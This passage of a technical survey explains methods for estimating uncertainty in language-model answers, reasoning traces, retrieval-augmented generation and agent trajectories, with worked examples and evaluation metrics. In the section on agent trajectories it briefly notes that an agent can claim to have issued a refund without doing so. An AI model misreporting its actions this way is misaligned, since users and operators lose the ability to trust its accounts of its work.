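Deg can also score individual answers. An answer's confidence is its degree divided by *m*, which is 0.6 for an Edinburgh answer and 0.2 for Glasgow. NumSet, EigV and semantic entropy score only the question as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples but checked the correctness of an answer generated separately at temperature 0.1, so a low entropy didn't guarantee that this answer belonged to the largest class.

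Eccentricity (Ecc), also from Lin and Trivedi, uses the eigenvectors of *L* to give each answer coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes kernel language entropy as using the Laplacian to model heat spreading through the same network, then computing an entropy from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

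### Errors in judging meaning

A mistaken split raises the uncertainty score and a mistaken merge lowers it. If the inference model separates one Edinburgh answer from the other two, the class sizes become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33. If it merges Glasgow with Edinburgh, the sizes become 4 and 1 and the entropy falls to 0.50. A mistaken merge is more dangerous in a system that withholds uncertain answers, because it hides a real disagreement.

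Errors can also make the result depend on the order of the answers. To save time, Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing class. This works if sameness of meaning is transitive, but Lin and Trivedi point out that an inference model's judgements need not be. Suppose the model matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins its class and C starts a new one, so the entropy is 0.64. If B comes first, A and C both join its class and the entropy is zero.

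An uncertainty score may be misleading even when the answers are compared correctly. Lin and Trivedi tried counting two answers as similar unless they contradicted each other. A model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its answers included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". Most of the answers were worthless, but the uncertainty score was low because few of them contradicted one another. The score was high when similarity was based on entailment instead.

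*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by comparing vectors instead of using an inference model. It converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. This avoids the inference model's errors but introduces others, since "1998" and "1999" may have vectors close enough to be grouped together even though they are different answers.

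### Probabilities, sample size and cost

If token probabilities are available, semantic entropy can use them instead of counting samples. It adds up the sequence probabilities of the distinct strings in each class, then rescales the class totals to sum to one. Suppose the three Edinburgh strings have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the other two answers have 0.05 each. The rescaled class probabilities are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.51, compared with 0.95 from counting.

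The name "semantic entropy" refers to more than one formula. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 estimator, as printed, takes the unweighted average of −log *p* over the classes found. For two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20, but the entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 formula weights each class by its probability and gives 0.33.

Small samples limit the discrete version. Five answers can't give an entropy above log 5, or 1.61, however many different answers the model could produce. An answer with probability 0.1 has a 59% chance of being absent from five samples and a 12% chance with twenty.

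Generating twenty answers takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one, and the answers form 190 pairs, each of which may need two comparisons. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, state that generating the answers takes most of the computation, because the inference model that compares them is much smaller than the model that generates them. Further scores from the same answers take little extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) derives several scores from the same twenty answers and combines them into one.

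Agreement scores depend mainly on decoding. Under greedy decoding every run gives the same answer, so the scores always show the minimum uncertainty. They fail in the same way on the self-consistent errors that Tan's group measured, because the runs agree on a wrong answer.

### Varied prompts

Repeated samples from one prompt can't show whether another wording would have changed the answer. Prompt perturbation tests this by altering the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. A program writes paraphrases, inserts characters such as tabs and line breaks, or changes the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. It then compares the original answer *r* with the answers *r*₁ to *r*ₘ to the altered prompts:

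confidence = (1/*M*) Σ similarity(*r*, *r*ᵢ).

If three of five altered prompts lead to an answer with the same meaning and two lead to unrelated ones, the confidence is 0.6. The method needs only text, and it requires one extra answer per altered prompt plus any computation used for paraphrasing.

A paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can inflate the uncertainty score. If "When did BSkyB launch its digital service?" becomes "When did BSkyB launch?", a well-informed model will correctly give a different date, and the difference will be counted as uncertainty. Random decoding can also change the answers, so Ou and colleagues list SPUQ, a paraphrasing method, under both input and decoding. Greedy decoding would isolate the effect of the prompt, but it would miss changes too small to alter the most likely token.

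### Varied weights

Repeated sampling also leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies the ensemble formula to semantic classes and finds that semantic entropy is exactly the formula's aleatoric term for one fixed model. Estimating the epistemic term requires averaging over plausible weights.

In theory, that average is an integral over every set of weights θ, each weighted by its probability given the training data:

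*P*(*x*) = ∫ *P*(*x*, θ) *p*(θ | data) dθ.

Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so researchers average over a few versions of the weights instead, as in the ensembles described earlier.

Low-rank adapters reduce the computation needed to train the versions. An adapter changes a large matrix of weights by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researcher trains several adapters from different random starts and runs the model once with each.

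A Laplace approximation needs only one trained adapter. It assumes that plausible adapter values follow a bell curve around the trained ones, and it estimates the curve's width from how quickly the training loss rises as the values change. If the loss near a parameter's best value θ̂ is ½*h*(θ − θ̂)², its estimated variance is 1/*h*. The standard deviation is 0.1 when *h* = 100 and rises to 0.5 when *h* = 4, because the loss is shallower and the data constrain the parameter less. Laplace-LoRA applies this to all the adapter's parameters after fine-tuning, while BLoB, a related method, learns the spread during fine-tuning.

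These methods respond to parameter uncertainty, but adapted versions of one model cover a narrow range of weights and can share its errors. The Laplace approximation covers an even narrower range because it only considers weights near one solution and can't find a different solution that fits the data equally well.

Researchers rarely run Bayesian and ensemble methods on the largest models. The developers of closed models usually don't release the weights, so outsiders can't train adapters on them or measure the curvature of the loss. Even with access, someone has to pay to fine-tune the model and then to run each version separately. Kuhn and colleagues say that training several whole models is often prohibitively expensive. Ou and colleagues' experiments reflect these obstacles. Their survey lists many Bayesian and ensemble methods, but none is among the 16 methods they compare on answers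 without reasoning traces, even though their open models have at most 4 billion parameters.

### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) comes from the Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first samples several answers. A new prompt lists these answers and repeats the most probable one, which the model must label "(a) True" or "(b) False". The confidence score is the probability of the token "a". The prompt can begin with up to 20 worked examples that include the correct verdicts, so the method needs some labelled data. Fewer examples fit when the questions are long.

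The verdict is a second prediction and has its own uncertainty. It depends on how the prompt describes the task, and it comes from the same weights that produced the answer. Reading the probability of "a" avoids a random draw but doesn't remove these influences. Ou and colleagues object that the method adds the uncertainty of judging to the uncertainty of answering.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When asked to judge its answers, it accepts 63 of the right ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 81 accepted answers, 78% are right, compared with 70% of all the answers, but the judging step has rejected seven right answers and accepted most of the wrong ones. A misconception learned in training may determine both the answer and the verdict.

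Verbalised confidence is simpler still. The prompt instructs the model to give a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" along with its answer, so the method works on any chatbot and adds a few tokens. Xia and colleagues list several variants. The model may generate several answers with a confidence for each, so that the software can keep the highest-rated one, or it may give its confidence in a second round after answering.

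The numbers are often too coarse to be useful. Shorinwa and colleagues report that they fall mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of 5. A model that strictly follows this pattern can give only five values, so a thousand answers would include many ties, and an operator couldn't identify the fifty most doubtful from the number alone. Sampling the stated number repeatedly and averaging would break some ties, but it would again mix decoding variation into the score.

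### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A learned probe skips the verbal judgement. While a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Farquhar and colleagues take the final hidden state *h* and train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model answers the question correctly:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* · *h* + *b*))).

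Training sets the weights *v* and the constant *b* using questions with known answers. After that, the score takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the activations. The idea comes from P(IK), a score in the Anthropic paper, where IK stands for "I know". For that score, the researchers trained the language model itself to predict whether it could answer a question.

Probes can detect errors that repeated sampling misses, because they learn from labelled mistakes, including those the model makes consistently. However, they rely on new questions being similar to the training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, and the Anthropic researchers reported that P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new tasks. A probe trained on trivia may have learned which trivia topics the model handles badly,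 and that is little help with medical questions.

Some scores use hidden states without any labels. Xia and colleagues describe one that is computed by sampling several answers, taking a vector for each from a middle layer, and measuring how far the vectors diverge using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. This is an agreement score that uses the language model's own representation of the text instead of an inference model.

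### Combining probability with agreement

Deg and discrete semantic entropy ignore token probabilities, and perplexity ignores the other answers the model might have given. *Semantic Density* (2024) combines the two kinds of information into a confidence for one particular answer. It places answers in a space of meanings and estimates how much of the model's probability lies close to the chosen answer. An estimate of this kind is a weighted average of similarities:

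density of *s* = Σ *p*ᵢ *k*(*s*, *s*ᵢ) / Σ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of sample *s*ᵢ and *k* is a similarity that falls with distance. If the five Scottish answers are equally probable and *k* is either 0 or 1, an Edinburgh answer scores 0.6 and Glasgow 0.2, the same as Deg's confidences. The results diverge when some samples are more probable than others. The paper objects to semantic entropy's yes-or-no test of equivalence, which discards information about how different two answers are.

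CoCoA (Confidence–Consistency Aggregation), from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), also rates a particular answer. It multiplies a token-based uncertainty *u* by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples:

CoCoA(*s*) = *u*(*s*) × (1/*M*) Σ (1 − similarity(*s*, *s*ᵢ)).

In the paper, *u* is either perplexity, mean token entropy or the negative log of the sequence probability. Suppose the model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.6, so that the negative log is 0.51, and the answer's average dissimilarity to the five samples is 0.4. The score is 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.20. For "Glasgow", with a probability of 0.2 and a dissimilarity of 0.8, the score is 1.29.

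When all the samples agree, the dissimilarity is zero, so multiplying by it makes the score zero however improbable the tokens are. This helps if the low probability comes only from varied wording, but it also gives a repeated error the lowest possible uncertainty. The paper also tests an additive version, which would keep the token-based term and its sensitivity to wording in such cases.

A combined score also requires the computation that each of its parts needs. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may require too much computation where users need a quick reply. The paper also converts CoCoA's raw values to a scale from 0 to 1 by clipping and normalising them across the dataset, so an answer's converted score depends on the other questions in the test.

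### Which stages each score responds to

Changing the prompt or the weights can change any score, but only a method that compares several prompts or several sets of weights measures that variation. In the table, "yes" means a method varies a stage or reads it directly. "Partly" means the stage affects the score through the answers, but the method doesn't measure it separately. Most scores depend on more than one stage, so a high value rarely shows where the uncertainty comes from.

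| Family | Access and extra work | Input | Parameter | Token-level | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy | Token probabilities; almost no extra work | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| NumSet, discrete semantic entropy, Deg, EigV | Text; several answers and comparisons | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities, semantic density, CoCoA | Token probabilities; several answers and comparisons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
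| Prompt perturbation | Text; several prompts and answers | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, if it samples |
| Adapter ensembles, Laplace approximation | Weights; fine-tuning and several runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it samples |
| P(True), verbalised confidence | One token probability or text; a further judgement | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Classifiers on hidden states | Activations; labelled training questions | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

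## How uncertainty passes through reasoning, retrieval and tool use

Researchers designed most of these scores for a short answer that directly follows a prompt. Many systems now write a long reasoning trace, read retrieved documents or carry out a series of actions before answering. Any of these steps can determine the answer, and a score computed from the final tokens then misses the earlier uncertainty.

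### Adding up the reasoning traces

A model that reasons first samples a trace *z* and then an answer *a*. The overall probability of an answer to prompt *x* is a sum over every trace the model might have written:

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *x*) *P*(*a* | *x*, *z*).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model can write only three traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They lead to A, B and A respectively. After each trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Then

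*P*(A) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.696.

Someone who reads the answer tokens of a single run will almost always see 99% confidence, yet about 30% of runs end in B.

The ensemble formula for splitting entropy also applies here, with traces in place of models. The overall answer distribution has an entropy of 0.614 nats, and the average entropy given a trace is 0.056 nats. The difference, 0.558 nats, is the mutual information between trace and answer, so the choice of trace accounts for 91% of the uncertainty about the answer.

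That uncertainty is still visible in the tokens of the trace, at the points where one line of reasoning splits from another. But much of the variation in those tokens is irrelevant to the answer. The three traces have an entropy of 1.03 nats, and 46% of it would remain if we already knew the answer, because two of the traces lead to A. In a real trace of a thousand tokens, many of the uncertain ones will concern wording or the order of the steps.

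Researchers can't list every trace, so they sample complete runs, generating a new trace for each, and count how often each answer appears. Ten runs would estimate the probability of answer A with a standard error of about 0.15.

### Ten steps at 95%

Small chances of error at each step can also add up over a long piece of reasoning. If ten steps are each 95% reliable and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For fifty steps, it is about 8%.

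Independence is a strong assumption, however. If we know only that each of ten steps succeeds in 95% of runs, all ten could succeed in anywhere from 50% to 95% of runs. The share is 50% if no run contains more than one failure, because the ten failure rates of 5% then add up, and 95% if all the failures occur in the same runs.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a two-step example to show that good confidence scores for each step aren't enough to work out how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose both steps succeed when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the step confidences are still correct and their product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

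In practice, an error in one step often causes errors in later ones. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time if every earlier step succeeded and always fails otherwise. The task succeeds about 60% of the time. Multiplying the ten observed success rates gives only about 6%, because those rates fall from 95% at the first step to about 60% at the tenth, and the product counts an early failure again at every later step. Lin and colleagues note that a product is exact, even when the steps depend on each other, if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. A model's stated confidence in a step may not equal that probability.

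Models also correct themselves, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the result. If each step has a 5% chance of error and the model repairs 60% of its errors, an uncorrected error remains at each step only 2% of the time, and all ten steps end up correct 82% of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates before repair therefore underestimates the chance of overall success. It overestimates that chance when success at one step makes the next one harder, as when an agent books the cheapest flight and then finds no hotel room on those dates.

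A product isn't the only way to combine step scores. This constructed example compares it with the minimum and the mean.

| Confidence in each step | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Two steps at 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The three rules rank these runs in three different orders. The product penalises length, and it ranks the two-step run highest although both of its steps are rather doubtful. The step at 0.50 barely lowers the mean. It determines the minimum, but a run with ten such steps would get the same minimum score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) cites *Deep Think with Confidence*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, for the claim that local signals, such as the least confident step, are more useful than global averages.

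### Following uncertainty along a trace

All three rules ignore the order of the steps. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* keeps some of that information by treating uncertainty as a curve that rises and falls as the model writes. At each token it computes three quantities:

- the entropy of the next-token distribution;
- *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the chosen token, so that the value is highest when *p* is 0.5;
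- the squared length of the gradient of *p* with respect to the weights, which approximates how much *p* would vary between plausible sets of weights.

It then computes the same three quantities for the model's final answer, measured from each point in the trace, which makes six curves in total. The paper reduces each curve to five numbers: the averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how closely the curve follows that line. The paper then trains a logistic regression on these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer is correct.

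The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the GSM8K mathematics problems and on ProntoQA, which contains short logic puzzles. Each model wrote one trace per question with greedy decoding. Each combination of model and dataset had its own classifier, which was tested on questions held out from training. The table compares the classifiers' AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, a 2025 score that measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform.

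| Model | GSM8K, trace curves | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, trace curves | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

On GSM8K, Self-Certainty worked better for the last two models, which were trained specifically to produce reasoning traces, than for the two Llama models. The trace curves worked for all five models. They also outperformed Circuit-Based Reasoning Verification, a 2026 method that examines the model's internal computation and reached 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K.

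The comparison with Self-Certainty somewhat favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled answers to questions of the same kind, whereas Self-Certainty needs no labels. The results on ProntoQA are also much less consistent, and for two models they are close to chance.

Most of the useful information came from the next-token curves. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, these alone gave an AUROC of 0.78, while the final-answer curves gave 0.68. This fits the sum over traces, in which much of the uncertainty is resolved before the answer. The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K, so a system might be able to abandon a bad trace early, though the paper didn't test this.

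Wrong traces generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell less as they went on. The paper's discussion section associates a steeper slope with wrong traces, but its abstract and detailed results support the opposite. The uncertainty curve was usually closer to a straight line for correct traces in Llama 3.1 and for wrong traces in the models trained for reasoning.

The gradient measure for the final answer was an exception because it was lower when the answer was wrong. The paper interprets this as a sign that wrong answers lie closer to the training data than right ones. That is possible, but the measure depends on approximations that the paper says cannot be strictly verified.

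In one example, a question about rolling a die asked how much more likely one event was than another. Qwen3 computed the probabilities correctly (50% and 25%) in both of two versions, and both times considered reporting either their difference or their ratio. In one version it chose the ratio and answered 200% instead of 25%. At that point the uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the trace had many other peaks, the largest at its opening and at the heading of the final answer, so it would be hard to find the mistake from the curve without already knowing where it was.

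The study also removed traces that never reached an answer, about 10% of those from DeepSeek R1 Distill and Qwen3. This may have excluded many of the hardest questions. Because each question had only one greedy trace, the results don't show how closely the curves match disagreement between complete runs.

### When a retrieved document raises confidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the prompt. The answer then depends on which documents the search returns, much as it depends on the trace. If half of the likely search results support A and half support B, a model that follows its documents will be confident in whichever answer they support. Repeated sampling with the same documents won't reveal that a different search result could change the answer.

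Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested how giving a model documents affects its uncertainty scores. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions from each of three trivia datasets. Each model answered without documents, with documents from ordinary search methods, and with documents chosen to be relevant or irrelevant. The researchers computed seven scores from ten sampled answers. The table gives average uncertainty on PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works. BM25 is a standard search method that matches words.

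| Model and score | No document | Irrelevant document | BM25 | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Deg | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2, EigV | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, Deg | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, EigV | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.08 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant document lowered uncertainty almost as much as a relevant one, although it did not help the model answer the question.

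When Llama 2 kept its answer despite an irrelevant document, its uncertainty often rose slightly. On PopQA, Deg rose from 0.26 to 0.31 in these cases. The fall in average uncertainty must therefore come from questions where the answer changed. The model may have begun to reply consistently that the document didn't contain the answer, or to copy the same wrong name from it, but we can't tell which from the averages.

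Soudani and colleagues also set out five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model receives accurate documents that don't contradict one another.

| What happens to the answer | What the uncertainty should do |
|---|---|
| It stays the same and the document supports it | Fall |
| It stays the same and the document contradicts it | Rise |
| It changes from wrong to right | Fall |
| It changes from right to wrong | Rise |
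| It stays the same and the document is unrelated | Stay about the same |

No score followed all five. The scores fell when they should have, but they mostly also fell when they should have risen. Some of Llama 2's answers on PopQA changed from right to wrong when the model was given documents from Contriever, a search method. The average Deg of those answers dropped from 0.32 to 0.12, which means the model was more consistent when giving the wrong answers than it had been when giving the right ones.

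Part of this failure may be less serious than it looks. In the main test, the researchers assumed that a document contradicted an answer if the answer was wrong, without checking the document. But a search can return a passage that supports a wrong answer, and it is reasonable for a model that relies on that passage to become more certain. A second version of the test, which used an inference model to compare documents with answers, gave similar results for the two rules that the scores violated most.

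The researchers then corrected the scores with a multiplier that depends on three things: whether the answer stayed the same, whether the document supports the old answer, and whether it supports the new one. In the best version, the multiplier is

1.20 − (0.05 × agreement + 0.05 × support for the old answer + 0.90 × support for the new answer),

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1 and a fact-checking model called MiniCheck judges the support. Full agreement and support multiply the uncertainty by 0.20, and none at all multiplies it by 1.20. With Contriever and Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

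Nearly all the weight is on whether the document supports the final answer, so the correction works mainly as a fact-check against the document. This helps when the document is reliable, but if the document is false, the multiplier lowers the uncertainty of an answer that repeats the falsehood. The models are also old, and newer ones may treat irrelevant documents differently.

### Passing uncertainty from one action to the next

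An agent is a model that works on a task by choosing actions, such as running a search, sending a message or changing a record, and reading the results. A complete sequence of actions and results is called a trajectory. Lin and colleagues point out that agents add sources of uncertainty outside the model, because a tool can return incomplete, outdated or wrong results. An agent can sometimes reduce this uncertainty by repeating the request or consulting another source. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which tools that supply evidence made agents overconfident, while tools that verify results could reduce the problem.

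Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, an early attempt to combine uncertainty over a trajectory, give each step its own weight. If step *i* has uncertainty *Uᵢ* and weight *Wᵢ*, the total for *N* steps is

*U* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*WᵢUᵢ*)²).

Squaring gives the most uncertain steps more influence. With every weight set to 1, uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.49, compared with a mean of 0.40. A step's weight is larger when the trajectory has drifted away from the question or when an action doesn't fit the result it produced. A smaller language model measures the drift and the mismatch. In the main version, a statistical model uses these measurements to estimate whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in AUROC on question-answering tasks, but the statistical model has to be trained on labelled trajectories.

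In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) criticise that need for labels and derive a method from information theory. They divide the uncertainty of each decision into an intrinsic part, which remains when the earlier decisions are fixed, and an inherited part, which is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open either of two files, and each file leads to a different command. The command then has no intrinsic uncertainty and 0.69 nats of inherited uncertainty from the choice of file.

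Computing the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every branch, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp samples some of them:

1. The model proposes ten possible decisions for the current step, at temperature 0.8.
2. The software picks one at random according to its probability, carries it out and adds the result to the context.
3. These two actions repeat until the agent gives its final answer. The result is one trajectory with ten candidate decisions at every step.
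4. The average negative log probability of the candidates gives the intrinsic uncertainty of each step.
5. For the inherited part, the software compares the chosen decision at each earlier step with the other candidates, using a simple measure of how similar the texts are. The more the candidates differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit.
6. The software adds up both parts over all steps, corrects for the length of the trajectory, and averages over ten trajectories. To score one particular answer, it uses only the trajectories that end in that answer.

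The experiments included AgentBench-OS, where an agent carries out tasks on a Linux computer, such as finding a file by name. Across five models, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best of seven ordinary scores, each averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, UProp averaged 0.63 and the best ordinary score averaged 0.59. UProp had the highest AUROC for four of the five models in each test.

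Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on AgentBench-OS by 0.04 to 0.07, which Duan and colleagues take as evidence that this part is essential. But for four of the five models, UProp without the inherited part also did worse than predictive entropy averaged over the steps, which estimates the intrinsic part in the same way. Some of the drop must therefore come from other details of the method, and UProp's advantage of about 0.02 over the best ordinary score is a better measure of what it adds.

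By the chain rule, a trajectory's entropy is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone, but the paper's total also includes the inherited parts. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely files, and that choice determines its next two commands. The trajectory's entropy is 0.69 nats, but adding the inherited parts counts the choice three times and gives 2.08 before the correction for length. The total is therefore better described as a score that gives extra weight to early decisions, although the paper presents it as an estimate of the trajectory's entropy. The score may still be a sensible way to predict failure.

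UProp also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same results, so it doesn't cover tools that fail at random or websites that change. It needs ten candidates at every step of ten trajectories, which is a lot of computation for a system that has to respond quickly.

### Simple scores on whole trajectories

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether simpler scores work for agents. They ran five models on 200 tool-use tasks from the BFCL benchmark and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which covers a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In τ²-bench, another language model played the customer.

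Scores based on the probabilities of the action tokens depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, the mean sequence probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, while the sequence probability of the opening turn had 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, the minimum length-corrected probability reached 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telephone tasks. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Scoring a run by its least confident step therefore doesn't carry over reliably to agents. Adapted versions of SAUP's weighting did no better on τ²-bench, where the strongest averaged 0.43. The adaptation was necessary because the benchmark lacks some of the information that SAUP uses.

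Other scores compared the original trajectory with three new attempts at the same task. One was the Jaccard similarity between the types of action in two attempts, instead of between the words in two answers. Another used a separate model to check whether two trajectories reached the same outcome.

| What the score uses | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of action tokens | None | 0.63 |
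| The agent's assessment of its own transcript | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three attempts and comparisons | 0.60 |
| Agreement between actions | Three attempts | 0.71 |
| Another model's judgement of the outcomes | Three attempts and three model calls | 0.69 |

These averages overstate the performance an operator could expect, because they use the best version in each family separately for every model and dataset, while an operator would have to choose a version in advance. The token-probability family benefits most from this, since it has the most versions.

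Comparing final messages worked worst on average, probably because an agent can say it issued a refund without having done so. Comparing whole trajectories also seems to capture more than comparing single decisions. When the researchers kept the transcript of an airline task fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action, the AUROC was at most 0.59. But agreement fails for agents as it does for short answers. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telephone tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and the judged score had an AUROC of 0.34.

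### When only the end of the task counts

In these experiments, an automatic check labels each trajectory a success or failure when it ends. Depending on the dataset, the check examines the final state of a database, whether the agent took certain required actions, or the agent's last message. An agent can succeed after repairing a mistake or fail because of one bad step after nine good ones. The label doesn't show which step was wrong, so researchers can't use it to test whether a score was high at the right moment. Bouchard and Chauhan add that the simulated customer may have caused some failures, and they recommend new experiments with labels for individual steps.

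Labelling steps requires a definition of a correct step, and Lin and colleagues compare two. The first counts a step as correct if it achieves its own immediate goal, such as finding the right customer record. An observer can often check this, but the step scores don't combine into the probability that the whole task succeeds. The second counts a step as correct if the task can still be completed afterwards. The step scores then combine exactly into that probability, but usually nobody can tell during the task whether it can still be completed.

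Researchers can avoid labelling individual steps by asking an agent to estimate, as it works, how likely the whole task is to succeed, then comparing those estimates with the eventual result. Lin and colleagues did this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. They assess the estimates separately at each checkpoint because early underconfidence could otherwise cancel out later overconfidence, and in their experiments pooling the checkpoints did hide overconfidence that appeared only late. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A late checkpoint includes only the trajectories that lasted that long, so its results may not apply to tasks the agent finishes quickly.

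An operator can't decide whether to intervene from a running estimate of the chance of success alone, even an accurate one. An agent with a 40% chance of success may be working on a task that nobody could complete, or it may need only one answer from the user. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of intervening now. Testing against final outcomes alone doesn't measure that benefit.

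## The metrics used to grade an uncertainty method

A developer choosing among these scores has to test them on answers whose correctness is known. The usual metrics measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another. All of them rely on the right-or-wrong labels being accurate, so mislabelled answers distort every metric.

The invented example below has only six answers, so each metric can be worked out by hand. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, as scored by an uncertainty method. The last column gives the share of kept answers that are wrong if a system keeps that answer and every answer above it.

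| Confidence | Outcome | Share wrong among the answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | Right | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | Right | 1/4 |
| 0.50 | Wrong | 2/5 |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 1/2 |

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers).

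The example has nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer at 0.95 scores higher than all three wrong ones, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The name comes from an equivalent definition, which Xia and colleagues describe. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold for accepting an answer is lowered.

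AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one leaves it at 7/9. Researchers can therefore compare an entropy, an eigenvalue score and a stated percentage without converting them to a common scale. Random confidences also have an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever share of the answers is right.

However, AUROC gives every pair the same weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. Suppose the outcomes, from most to least confident, were right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The AUROC would again be 7/9. But if a system kept only its two most confident answers, both would be right in this order and only one would be right in the original order.

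The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) gives more weight to the top of the ranking. A common way to compute it is to go down the list, note the share of right answers so far each time a right answer appears, and average these shares. In the example they are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which gives 0.81. Someone looking for errors would start from the least confident answer and do the same for the wrong answers, which gives 1, 1 and 3/5, or 0.87. Both are valid AUPRCs for the same six answers, so a paper has to state whether it counts right or wrong answers.

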